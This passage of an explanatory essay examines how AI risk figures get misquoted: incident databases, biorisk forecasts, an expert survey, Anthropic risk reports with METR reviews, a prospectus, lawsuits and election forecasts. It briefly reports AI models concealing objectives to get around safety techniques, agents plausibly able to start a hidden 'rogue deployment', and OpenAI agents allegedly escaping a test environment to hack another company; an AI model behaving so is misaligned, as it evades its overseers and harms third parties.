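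In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), one of the database's makers, calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" and mentions that *The Guardian* relied on its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". But the guide he wrote with Atherton says that the database is weakest when people treat it as a complete census. It warns that English-language reports, prominent companies and spectacular events are probably overrepresented, and that a lack of entries doesn't show that a country has no incidents. These caveats are in section 11 of the guide, where someone who copies the yearly total probably won't see them.

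Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Anyone could turn this into a ranking of the most dangerous companies. But both companies have very large numbers of users, and Atherton and McGregor caution that a high count may just reflect a broad range of products. Counts can also change without any new incidents, when editors merge two records or correct a label.

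People who want a bigger total or a falling trend can find both in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, over ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. That total includes dangers that haven't yet caused harm, and Mengesha and colleagues found many duplicates in the monitor. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this shows only that other AI news grew faster, which a product launch or a share offering could cause.

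The total would be harder to misuse if the database's makers always published it with a rough measure of AI use and a note on how the editors' workload had changed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, a pace of nearly 600 a year. Some of these entries may concern much older events, so that pace isn't directly comparable with the 362 for 2025.

### The epidemic forecast

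A government that wants to prevent a harm before it appears in any database needs a forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of whether AI could make epidemics more likely. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' medians were as follows.

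| What the experts had to assume | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous piece of laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

A headline might read "Experts see 1.5 percent risk of AI epidemic". It would leave out the condition that raises the figure to five times the baseline, and the safeguards that the experts thought could remove most of the added risk. Someone could also turn the figure into a 14 percent chance over a decade by assuming that it stays the same every year. That sounds much more alarming, but the experts forecast only 2028.

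It is also wrong to quote 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 percent in a row as the rise and fall of a single risk, as a more careful writer might, because the 0.4 percent is a reduction from 1.25 percent in a different scenario. The experts did not estimate how far safeguards would reduce the 1.5 percent. The difference is probably small, but the institute could have prevented the confusion by giving both sets of figures for one scenario.

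The institute also left a safeguard out of its own summary. The key findings of its memo include measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Further down, the institute adds that the leading models would have to be proprietary, with their developers keeping the underlying files private. This is demanding because several companies publish powerful models for anyone to download. Someone who reads only the key findings will think the remedy is easier than the one the experts assessed.

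Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them by April 2025, so the baseline of 0.3 percent was out of date almost immediately. An expert who held both median answers would have given the capability at most a 20 percent chance of arriving by early 2026, the date in the question, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent.

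The current risk may be below 1.5 percent. Experts who expected this capability in the 2030s may have pictured AI that was also much better at everything else, so passing a written test early may matter less than they assumed. Later evidence suggested the same. In mid-2025, a group called Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results.

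Their estimates also fell within a much narrower range after they saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. In the extinction tournament, months of argument had barely narrowed the gap. The trial probably made the difference by giving the forecasters a result to argue from. They also predicted that the risk would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found that AI improved performance fivefold.

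A campaigner can still accurately say that AI has met a condition that experts associated with a fivefold rise in risk, and this is a fair argument for adopting the safeguards. But anyone who quotes the 1.5 percent as a current estimate should add that it was a conditional forecast made before the trial.

### The survey of 272 experts

The 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm mentioned at the start came from a much broader study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but each specialist rated only those within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for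 the five years to September 2030.

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after learning that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Readers cannot tell from the answers how much of the 21.5 percent refers to deaths and how much to money.

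Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The survey's definition, which also counts financial losses, comes several paragraphs later. Scribner reused the chart in September, the day after Hubinger's post, under a heading about how AI would "kill us all". The chart's figures were correct, but the heading presented a survey that counted expensive cyberattacks as evidence about extinction.

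The chart's phrase "current business path" also needs explaining. It refers to the study's "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations keep their existing practices but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In ordinary speech, the current path includes whatever people are already likely to do, such as passing laws and improving safeguards, but the scenario excludes all new measures of this kind.

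The experts also rated a second scenario, in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

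The chart omits the intervals and the last column. Axios' July article mentions mitigations but says that the chances "remained above 10%", which is wrong for two of the five risks it lists. Burnham's article, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, gives both scenarios, and Axios linked to it under the chart. A second bar for each risk would have shown readers that the experts thought cheap measures could nearly halve the largest figures.

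Other summaries made the risk sound smaller. University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts saw at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI, but the study found that 18 separate risks each had at least that probability. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, then put the odds of catastrophe from "rogue or weaponized" AI at 10 percent, about half the probability the experts gave the closest categories.

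The study has no combined figure, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for one. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would equal the largest single estimate, 21.5 percent. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The university's "at least 10 per cent" is therefore true, but it gives readers very little information. The researchers were right to warn readers against combining the numbers, and their university could have avoided the problem by keeping "18 of 24 risks" in its announcement.

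There are also reasons to think the estimates are too high. Of 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20 percent completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. People tend to specialise in dangers that worry them, and each expert rated only their own specialities. Even with mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, including the risk of AI working less well for some groups of people. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may well put a few in the last one out of caution, so small probabilities in this format probably mean less than they appear to.

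Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and call 10 percent a reference level rather than an objective threshold. Yet they write that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. That comparison makes sense only if the 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of the risk. A policymaker can still use the ranking, which depends less on the exact numbers, to decide which dangers to examine first.

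### When a warning changes the outcome

A published forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose governments read the epidemic study and require the safeguards, and no such epidemic happens in 2028. That would be very weak evidence for the critics who will say the warning was exaggerated, or for the supporters who will say it worked. In the scenario where AI helps non-experts, the median expert gave a 98.75 percent chance of no epidemic without safeguards and 99.6 percent with them, so a year without an epidemic would be almost equally likely in both cases.

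The effect of a warning is easier to see when the harm is common. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's failure rate in difficult conversations about self-harm was about 60 percent until July 2025, then fell to 20 percent in August and September and 8 percent from October. By then, several deaths had drawn press coverage and lawsuits, and OpenAI was publishing updates on its work to prevent suicide. Public pressure probably contributed, though newer models might have improved anyway. A forecast that assumed the rate would stay at 60 percent would have been badly wrong by the end of the year, perhaps because people had responded to the problem it described.

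Forecasts of incident counts can be self-fulfilling. If a widely read report predicts that AI incidents will double, more journalists will look for them and more readers will submit them to incident databases. The count could then double with no change in harm. This is a good reason to forecast the harm itself where it can be measured, and to avoid using the number of database entries to settle a bet or trigger a rule.

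Forecasters can protect themselves from looking wrong by publishing one figure that assumes a stated measure is adopted and another that assumes it isn't, and by describing the measure precisely enough for people to tell later whether it was adopted. The epidemic study mostly does this, since anyone can check whether a country has passed a law on screening orders. Only the forecast whose assumption held can be scored, but people will know which one that is.

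The survey of 272 experts will be harder to judge. Its team described each scenario in about a sentence and admits that experts may have imagined different policies. By September 2030 governments will surely have done something about AI, and people will disagree about whether it amounted to "pragmatic mitigations" or business as usual.

The survey's numbers are still high enough to test. Its business-as-usual estimates imply an expected total of at least 2.5 risks that lead to catastrophe by 2030. That total adds the five largest estimates, at least 10 percent for each of the other 13 risks above that level, and at least 5 percent for each of the remaining six. The same calculation with mitigations gives at least 1.5. These expected totals hold whether or not the risks are independent, although one disaster could count under several headings. If no such catastrophe has happened by the deadline,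 the experts can reasonably credit mitigations for only part of the gap between the business-as-usual total and zero.

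## Laboratories' risk reports in regulation and court

AI companies also publish official assessments of their own models. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's policy on which precautions a model's abilities would call for. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its safety test results. A risk report covers the models a company was using on some date and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they were. These documents often use a word such as "low" or "unlikely" where Hubinger gave a percentage.

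### What "very low" covers

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. A company could accurately quote METR as saying "we agree with the bottom-line conclusion", and a critic could quote "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" from the same review.

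By August, Anthropic was calling the risk "low". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed again, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't tell from the words alone whether the risk had risen by half or tenfold since February. The IPCC's climate scientists avoid this problem by tying such words to percentage ranges.

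The words are harder still to interpret when one rests on others. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning harmful tendencies that show up in most situations. It supports this with four arguments, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose "somewhat unlikely" means 30 percent and "unlikely" means 15, and that each argument alone would bring a reader there from even odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply:

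(0.3/0.7)² × (0.15/0.85)² ≈ 0.006

That is a probability of about 0.6 percent. If all four arguments draw on the same evidence, the reader should stay near 15 percent. Two of them concern how Anthropic trains its models, so there is probably some overlap in the evidence.

Anthropic also writes that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That estimate applies only if the "very unlikely" misalignment exists. A campaigner could quote it alone as an admission that the company might fail to contain its own AI, so a fair quotation includes both phrases.

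### How "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. If a model fails at tasks much easier than making a weapon, the company has good evidence that it can't help with the weapon. Once the model passes them, the company loses that evidence, but the results don't show that the model can help make a weapon. A company might therefore write "cannot rule out" whether it thinks the chance is 5 percent or 60 percent.

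The phrase is too long and weak for a headline, and "AI can help build bioweapons" is shorter. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made a similar change when it announced the lawsuit described below. The headline of its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The complaint describes cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out, but its opening pages present bioweapons as a risk.

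Smaller qualifiers are also easy to drop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. Without "plausibly" and "minimal", the finding reads as a claim that AI agents are ready to rebel.

Marketing can instead make a finding sound more reassuring than it is. For example, an advertisement might read "Independent evaluators confirm our models are low-risk". METR did agree with "low" in August, but only about catastrophes from automated research, and only for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It made no finding about whether the models give bad medical advice, or about the next model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states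 that Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. But where a company has a veto, readers can see only the reviews it allowed, so a favourable one is weaker evidence.

### The factor of two

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The difference between a factor of 1.9 and 2 can therefore determine whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

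In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The published wording was less informative because it would be equally true of a speedup of 1.1.

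METR then published its own study on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, its staff examined internal test scores and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) gives the figures behind this estimate.

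| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Speed-up in METR's main analysis of benchmark scores |
| 1.5–2.8 | Confidence interval for that, covering only uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1–2.9 | Results under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are |
| 1.4 | Result when the analysis includes other companies' models |
| 1.3–3 | Speeds that would not have surprised the team |
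| 12 | How many times faster staff felt they worked, in informal polls |

Lorica fitted most of these limits into a two-minute article. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks and changes the baseline. Cotra also changes the baseline, to the previous twelve months. The period matters because METR thought a slow stretch before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, keeps the range of 1.3 to 3 but labels it "CI", which most readers will take for a confidence interval, although the range was the team's judgement of what wouldn't have surprised them.

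Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, used the factor of two to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each supplied half of the old pace and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model their labour must speed up by the square of three, or nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten, close to the 12 in the staff polls.

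Each step is reasonable, but squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If the starting figure is 1.4 instead of 2, methods improve 1.8 times as fast and labour speeds up only 3.2 times. Across the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the speedup runs from about 1.4 to 23 times. People who repeat "ten times" without the range leave out this very wide uncertainty.

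Outsiders can't narrow that range, because they can't see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to rivals and possibly dangerous. It is also convenient for the company, and only METR's staff can judge whether it was mostly sound or mostly convenient. METR did at least state where the redactions affected its conclusions.

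### What the share prospectus warns of

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026 and warned investors in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company added that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, finds that Anthropic's risk section has more than four times as many words as Meta's did.

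A filing can list many risks without being frank about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the same filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Still, the company could hardly have left existential risk out. The State of AI, a news site, had pointed out in advance that the company's own alignment science lead would be publicly contradicting any filing that underplayed the risk.

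American securities law gives companies a strong reason to warn broadly about risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement omits a material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company may therefore have to pay damages for leaving out a risk, but not for warning of one that never happens. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied such warnings in September with a draft risk factor offering "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

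For this reason, "could" in a prospectus is very weak evidence about likelihood. Statements about what has already happened are better evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The first of these statements is a finding, so anyone assessing the company should give it more weight than the warnings about humanity.

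### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Two days after Anthropic amended its prospectus, the passage about insurers was in a lawsuit. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

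- letting AI improve itself recursively
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that could slip out of their developers' control

They also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from researching such systems on its own.

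In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs use the companies' own words against them. They write that the defendants predict catastrophe, that "Defendants are not wrong", and that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Of the leaders' warnings in this part of the complaint, only Amodei's includes a percentage, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

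The plaintiffs quote Amodei more carefully than some journalists do. Nolan, for example, turns "really, really badly" into AI that "destroys humanity". But the plaintiffs also write that the defendants assign "intolerably high odds" to devastation that includes the death of every human being. That claim attributes individuals' estimates to companies, and fits Hubinger's post much better than Amodei's words. Several of the quotations come from news articles rather than the original documents, so a reporter's mistake could have ended up in court.

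Altman's remark is also eleven years old and concerned AI in general. It shows he was aware of the danger, but not what OpenAI knew about any model it has built since. The incidents are stronger evidence, and the plaintiffs open with one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. That part of the case would be just as strong if every leader had kept quiet about extinction.

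Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed a reply by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny. The plaintiffs may have trouble getting a court to act on a disaster that hasn't happened, a difficulty that lawyers discuss in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a different kind of case against OpenAI. It alleges that the company warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while misleading the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The warnings help to prove that OpenAI foresaw the danger, but the alleged wrong is that it did not do what it said it was doing.

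### What the state laws compel and punish

Companies can't avoid these problems by publishing nothing, because some states require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

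Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty for failing to publish required documents, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. The law does not penalize an alarming estimate. But penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. A state can enforce "We will pause if our tests show X" but can hardly enforce "we will consider appropriate measures." The rule is still worth having, because otherwise a company could break even the strictest framework without penalty.

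Federal action is harder to connect with anything the companies published. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic's published findings about the models' abilities contributed to that decision. A laboratory that suspected its findings had contributed would have a reason to publish vaguer ones next time. The government could reduce that incentive by explaining what evidence it used.

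### Does liability make laboratories say less?

If lawyers quote every frank estimate in court, companies may learn to say less or to hedge everything. The prospectus is some evidence for this, since a law that punishes omissions led the company to write 69,800 words in which "could" means very little. Anthropic's two versions of its August report also suggest that a company is more candid when outsiders can't quote it, although commercial secrecy may explain the difference between the versions better than fear of lawsuits.

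Disclosure exists partly for accountability, so it would be strange to require companies to publish their view of the dangers and then forbid anyone to hold them to it. Saying less also gives a company little protection. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with redacted documents and "self-serving blog posts", so its reticence became part of the case against it. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand internal documents, so an unpublished estimate may come out anyway and look worse for having been hidden.

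The main danger is that companies stop estimating how likely a catastrophe is, because estimates that don't exist can't be subpoenaed or embarrass the company. Outsiders would hardly notice the change, and managers would make worse decisions without them.

Companies can also be sued for acting on their warnings. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. A developer that warns of danger may therefore face lawsuits both for carrying on and for agreeing with its rivals to stop. Congress or a regulator could remove the antitrust risk by approving such agreements, which would do more for safety than persuading companies to choose their words carefully.

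Some laws already protect honest estimates. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A researcher who publishes a 2 percent risk estimate that proves too low should therefore be safe under that law, but someone could still quote the estimate in a suit under another law. Federal securities law goes further and shields many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, though not those in a company's first share offering.

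A similar rule for AI could provide that an honest estimate, published with its method, can't by itself prove that a company acted unlawfully. Plaintiffs could still sue over a harm, and could cite the estimate if the company claimed the harm had surprised it. Companies might attach the same stock warnings to every estimate to qualify for the protection, as they already do in securities filings. Requiring each estimate to state an event, deadline and method would make that harder, because stock warnings can't supply those details.

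## US election forecasts since 2016

Election forecasters in the United States have already faced most of the problems described so far, including misreadings, gaming and a lawsuit. Unlike people who estimate the chance of extinction, they can check their forecasts against results every two years. Polls are more than a century old, but forecasts became prominent only in the past decade and a half, according to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *What's the point of election forecasts* (2024).

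### From polls to a win probability

A poll estimates how people would vote now. A forecaster turns an average of polls into a win probability by asking how wrong the polls might be. Suppose the average puts a candidate 3 points ahead, and that past errors in such leads had a standard deviation of 4 points, which means that about two results in three fell within 4 points of the polls. The candidate loses only if the polls are wrong by more than 3 points in the opponent's favour. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

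P(win) = Φ(lead / σ) = Φ(3/4) ≈ 0.77

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its centre. If σ is 2 points, the chance is Φ(3/2), or about 93 percent. The polls are the same in both cases, so the choice of σ makes the whole difference.

Forecasters can easily choose too small a σ by counting only sampling error, which comes from the chance of who happens to answer. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites research that put the total error of polls at about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. According to *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026), polls in 2020 gave Democrats a lead of about 7 points in the national House vote, but they won it by 3. A miss at least that large is ordinary if σ is 4 points, but should happen in only about one election in 20 if σ is 2.

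Presidential forecasts also need an assumption about how polling errors in different states are related, because candidates win state by state. Suppose a candidate leads in three states, has a 20 percent chance of losing each, and loses the election only by losing all three. If the errors are independent, the chance of defeat is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If the polls in all three states share the same error, the candidate loses all of them or none, and the chance of defeat is 20 percent.

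### The 2016 forecasts

Hillary Clinton was the favourite in every major forecast on election day in 2016. iMediaEthics gives the final figures from the New York Times and Nate Silver's forecasting site, FiveThirtyEight. The third figure in the table, from the Princeton Election Consortium, was at the top of the 70 to 99 percent range that Messing reports in Good Authority. The last column shows the σ that would produce each figure from a 3-point lead in a single national vote. The real models were more complicated, but the column roughly shows how much their assumptions differed.

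| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | σ that gives this from a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71.4% | 5.3 points |
| New York Times | 85% | 2.9 points |
| Princeton Election Consortium | about 99% | 1.3 points |

The forecasters had largely the same polls. FiveThirtyEight assumed that a polling error in one state would probably occur in similar states, and it allowed for larger errors overall. Westwood and colleagues blame the forecasts above 90 percent on a failure to allow for total error, including errors that polls share. Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points, Michigan by 0.2 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so similar states did share polling errors.

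In 2016, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning, slightly better than the chance of tossing two heads in a row. Many people still called its forecast a failure after he won. Westwood and colleagues attribute this to people's habit of turning a probability into a yes or no, so that they read "85 percent" as "she will win". People who hear a 35 percent chance of rain take an umbrella because they have seen many such days, but they have no comparable experience of elections. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes* reports that many people took the forecasts to mean Clinton was guaranteed to win. As late as 2024, Washington Monthly wrote that no such model had predicted Trump's victory, treating a 29 percent chance as if it had ruled out a win.

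The public was right to be annoyed with some of the forecasters. Trump's win was 29 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's forecast as on one that gave Clinton a 99 percent chance, so a single election was strong evidence against the most confident model. His win was only about twice as likely on FiveThirtyEight's forecast as on the New York Times's, which is very weak evidence for choosing between those two. The general verdict that "the forecasters got it wrong" blamed the best forecasters too much and the worst too little.

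Officials, like voters, were too confident that Clinton would win. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress shortly before the vote that he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails, and later said he had been certain she would win. Westwood and colleagues also cite reports that the Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to its muted response to Russian interference.

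### What win probabilities do to readers

Westwood and colleagues ran two main experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans from a Pew Research Center panel read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who didn't. Some saw their candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. The researchers calculated both numbers from the same simulated polls, so "55 percent of the vote" and "87 percent chance of winning" describe the same race.

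| What people saw | Vote share they then expected | Chance of winning they then gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide, and on average they were 7 percent more certain about who would win. About 9 percent of them seem to have read the probability as a share of the vote, compared with about 2 percent of people who saw both the probability and the vote share. Adding a margin of error to the vote share did not change people's answers.

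The researchers present this as evidence against win probabilities, but the table also shows a problem with vote shares. People who saw "55 percent of the vote" underestimated the chance of winning by 27 points, compared with 17 points for people who saw the chance itself. Win probabilities are better for showing who will probably win, but vote shares are better for showing the margin. The 87 percent was exactly right only because the researchers had invented the polls. Real forecasters often underestimate their errors, so a reader who sees 87 percent and assumes 70 may be reasonable.

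The second experiment tested behaviour. In it, 1,171 people played an election game over five rounds. Each player had $15 and belonged to a team. Voting cost $1, and players won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, both set at random. Voting fell as the chance of winning moved away from 50 percent. A chance 20 points above 50 percent lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance 40 points above lowered it by 6.9.

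The researchers detected no effect of vote share, but their estimates for one point of probability and one point of vote share were similar (0.17 and 0.13). The vote shares ranged only from 40 to 60 percent, so the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Win probabilities probably do more harm to turnout mainly because they can move much further from 50 percent.

### Did forecasts lower real turnout?

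The game leaves out most of the reasons people vote. Players who cared only about money should have voted only if they had at least a 25 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. Real voters have almost no chance of that but vote anyway, often from a sense of duty, and those who do may not care about the odds. In the first experiment, about 93 percent said they would vote, whatever forecast they had seen, although saying so took no effort.

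Evidence from real elections is mixed. In French overseas territories that voted after exit polls were out, turnout was 12 points lower, but an exit poll is much closer to a result than a forecast is. Field experiments in the US found that postcards saying a race was close had no effect on turnout, while telephone calls with the same message had some effect. In 2020, turnout was the highest in more than a century even though forecasts heavily favoured Joe Biden. Many other things were different that year, so this shows only that turnout can be high despite a lopsided forecast.

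Forecasts could have changed the 2016 result only by discouraging one side more than the other. In the game, likely winners and likely losers stayed away about equally. The researchers argue that the imbalance came from the audience, since every site that published a win probability had a left-leaning readership, and more than 30 percent of Democrats in a national survey expected the winner to win "by quite a bit". Clinton would have won if about 1.7 percent more of her supporters had voted in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. That is between a quarter and a half of the effect in the game, so it isn't far-fetched that forecasts changed the result. But the calculation assumes that all of her supporters saw the forecasts and none of Trump's did. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* concedes that the research can't show definitively whether forecasts were decisive.

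### Why a forecaster might shade the number

Because readers misread forecasts, forecasters have reasons to publish something other than what they believe. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) argue that incentives can shape a forecast, especially its stated uncertainty, because calibration is hard to check. They also say that raising this with forecasters shouldn't be taboo. Two of the four had their own forecast in *The Economist* that year, so the argument applied to their work too.

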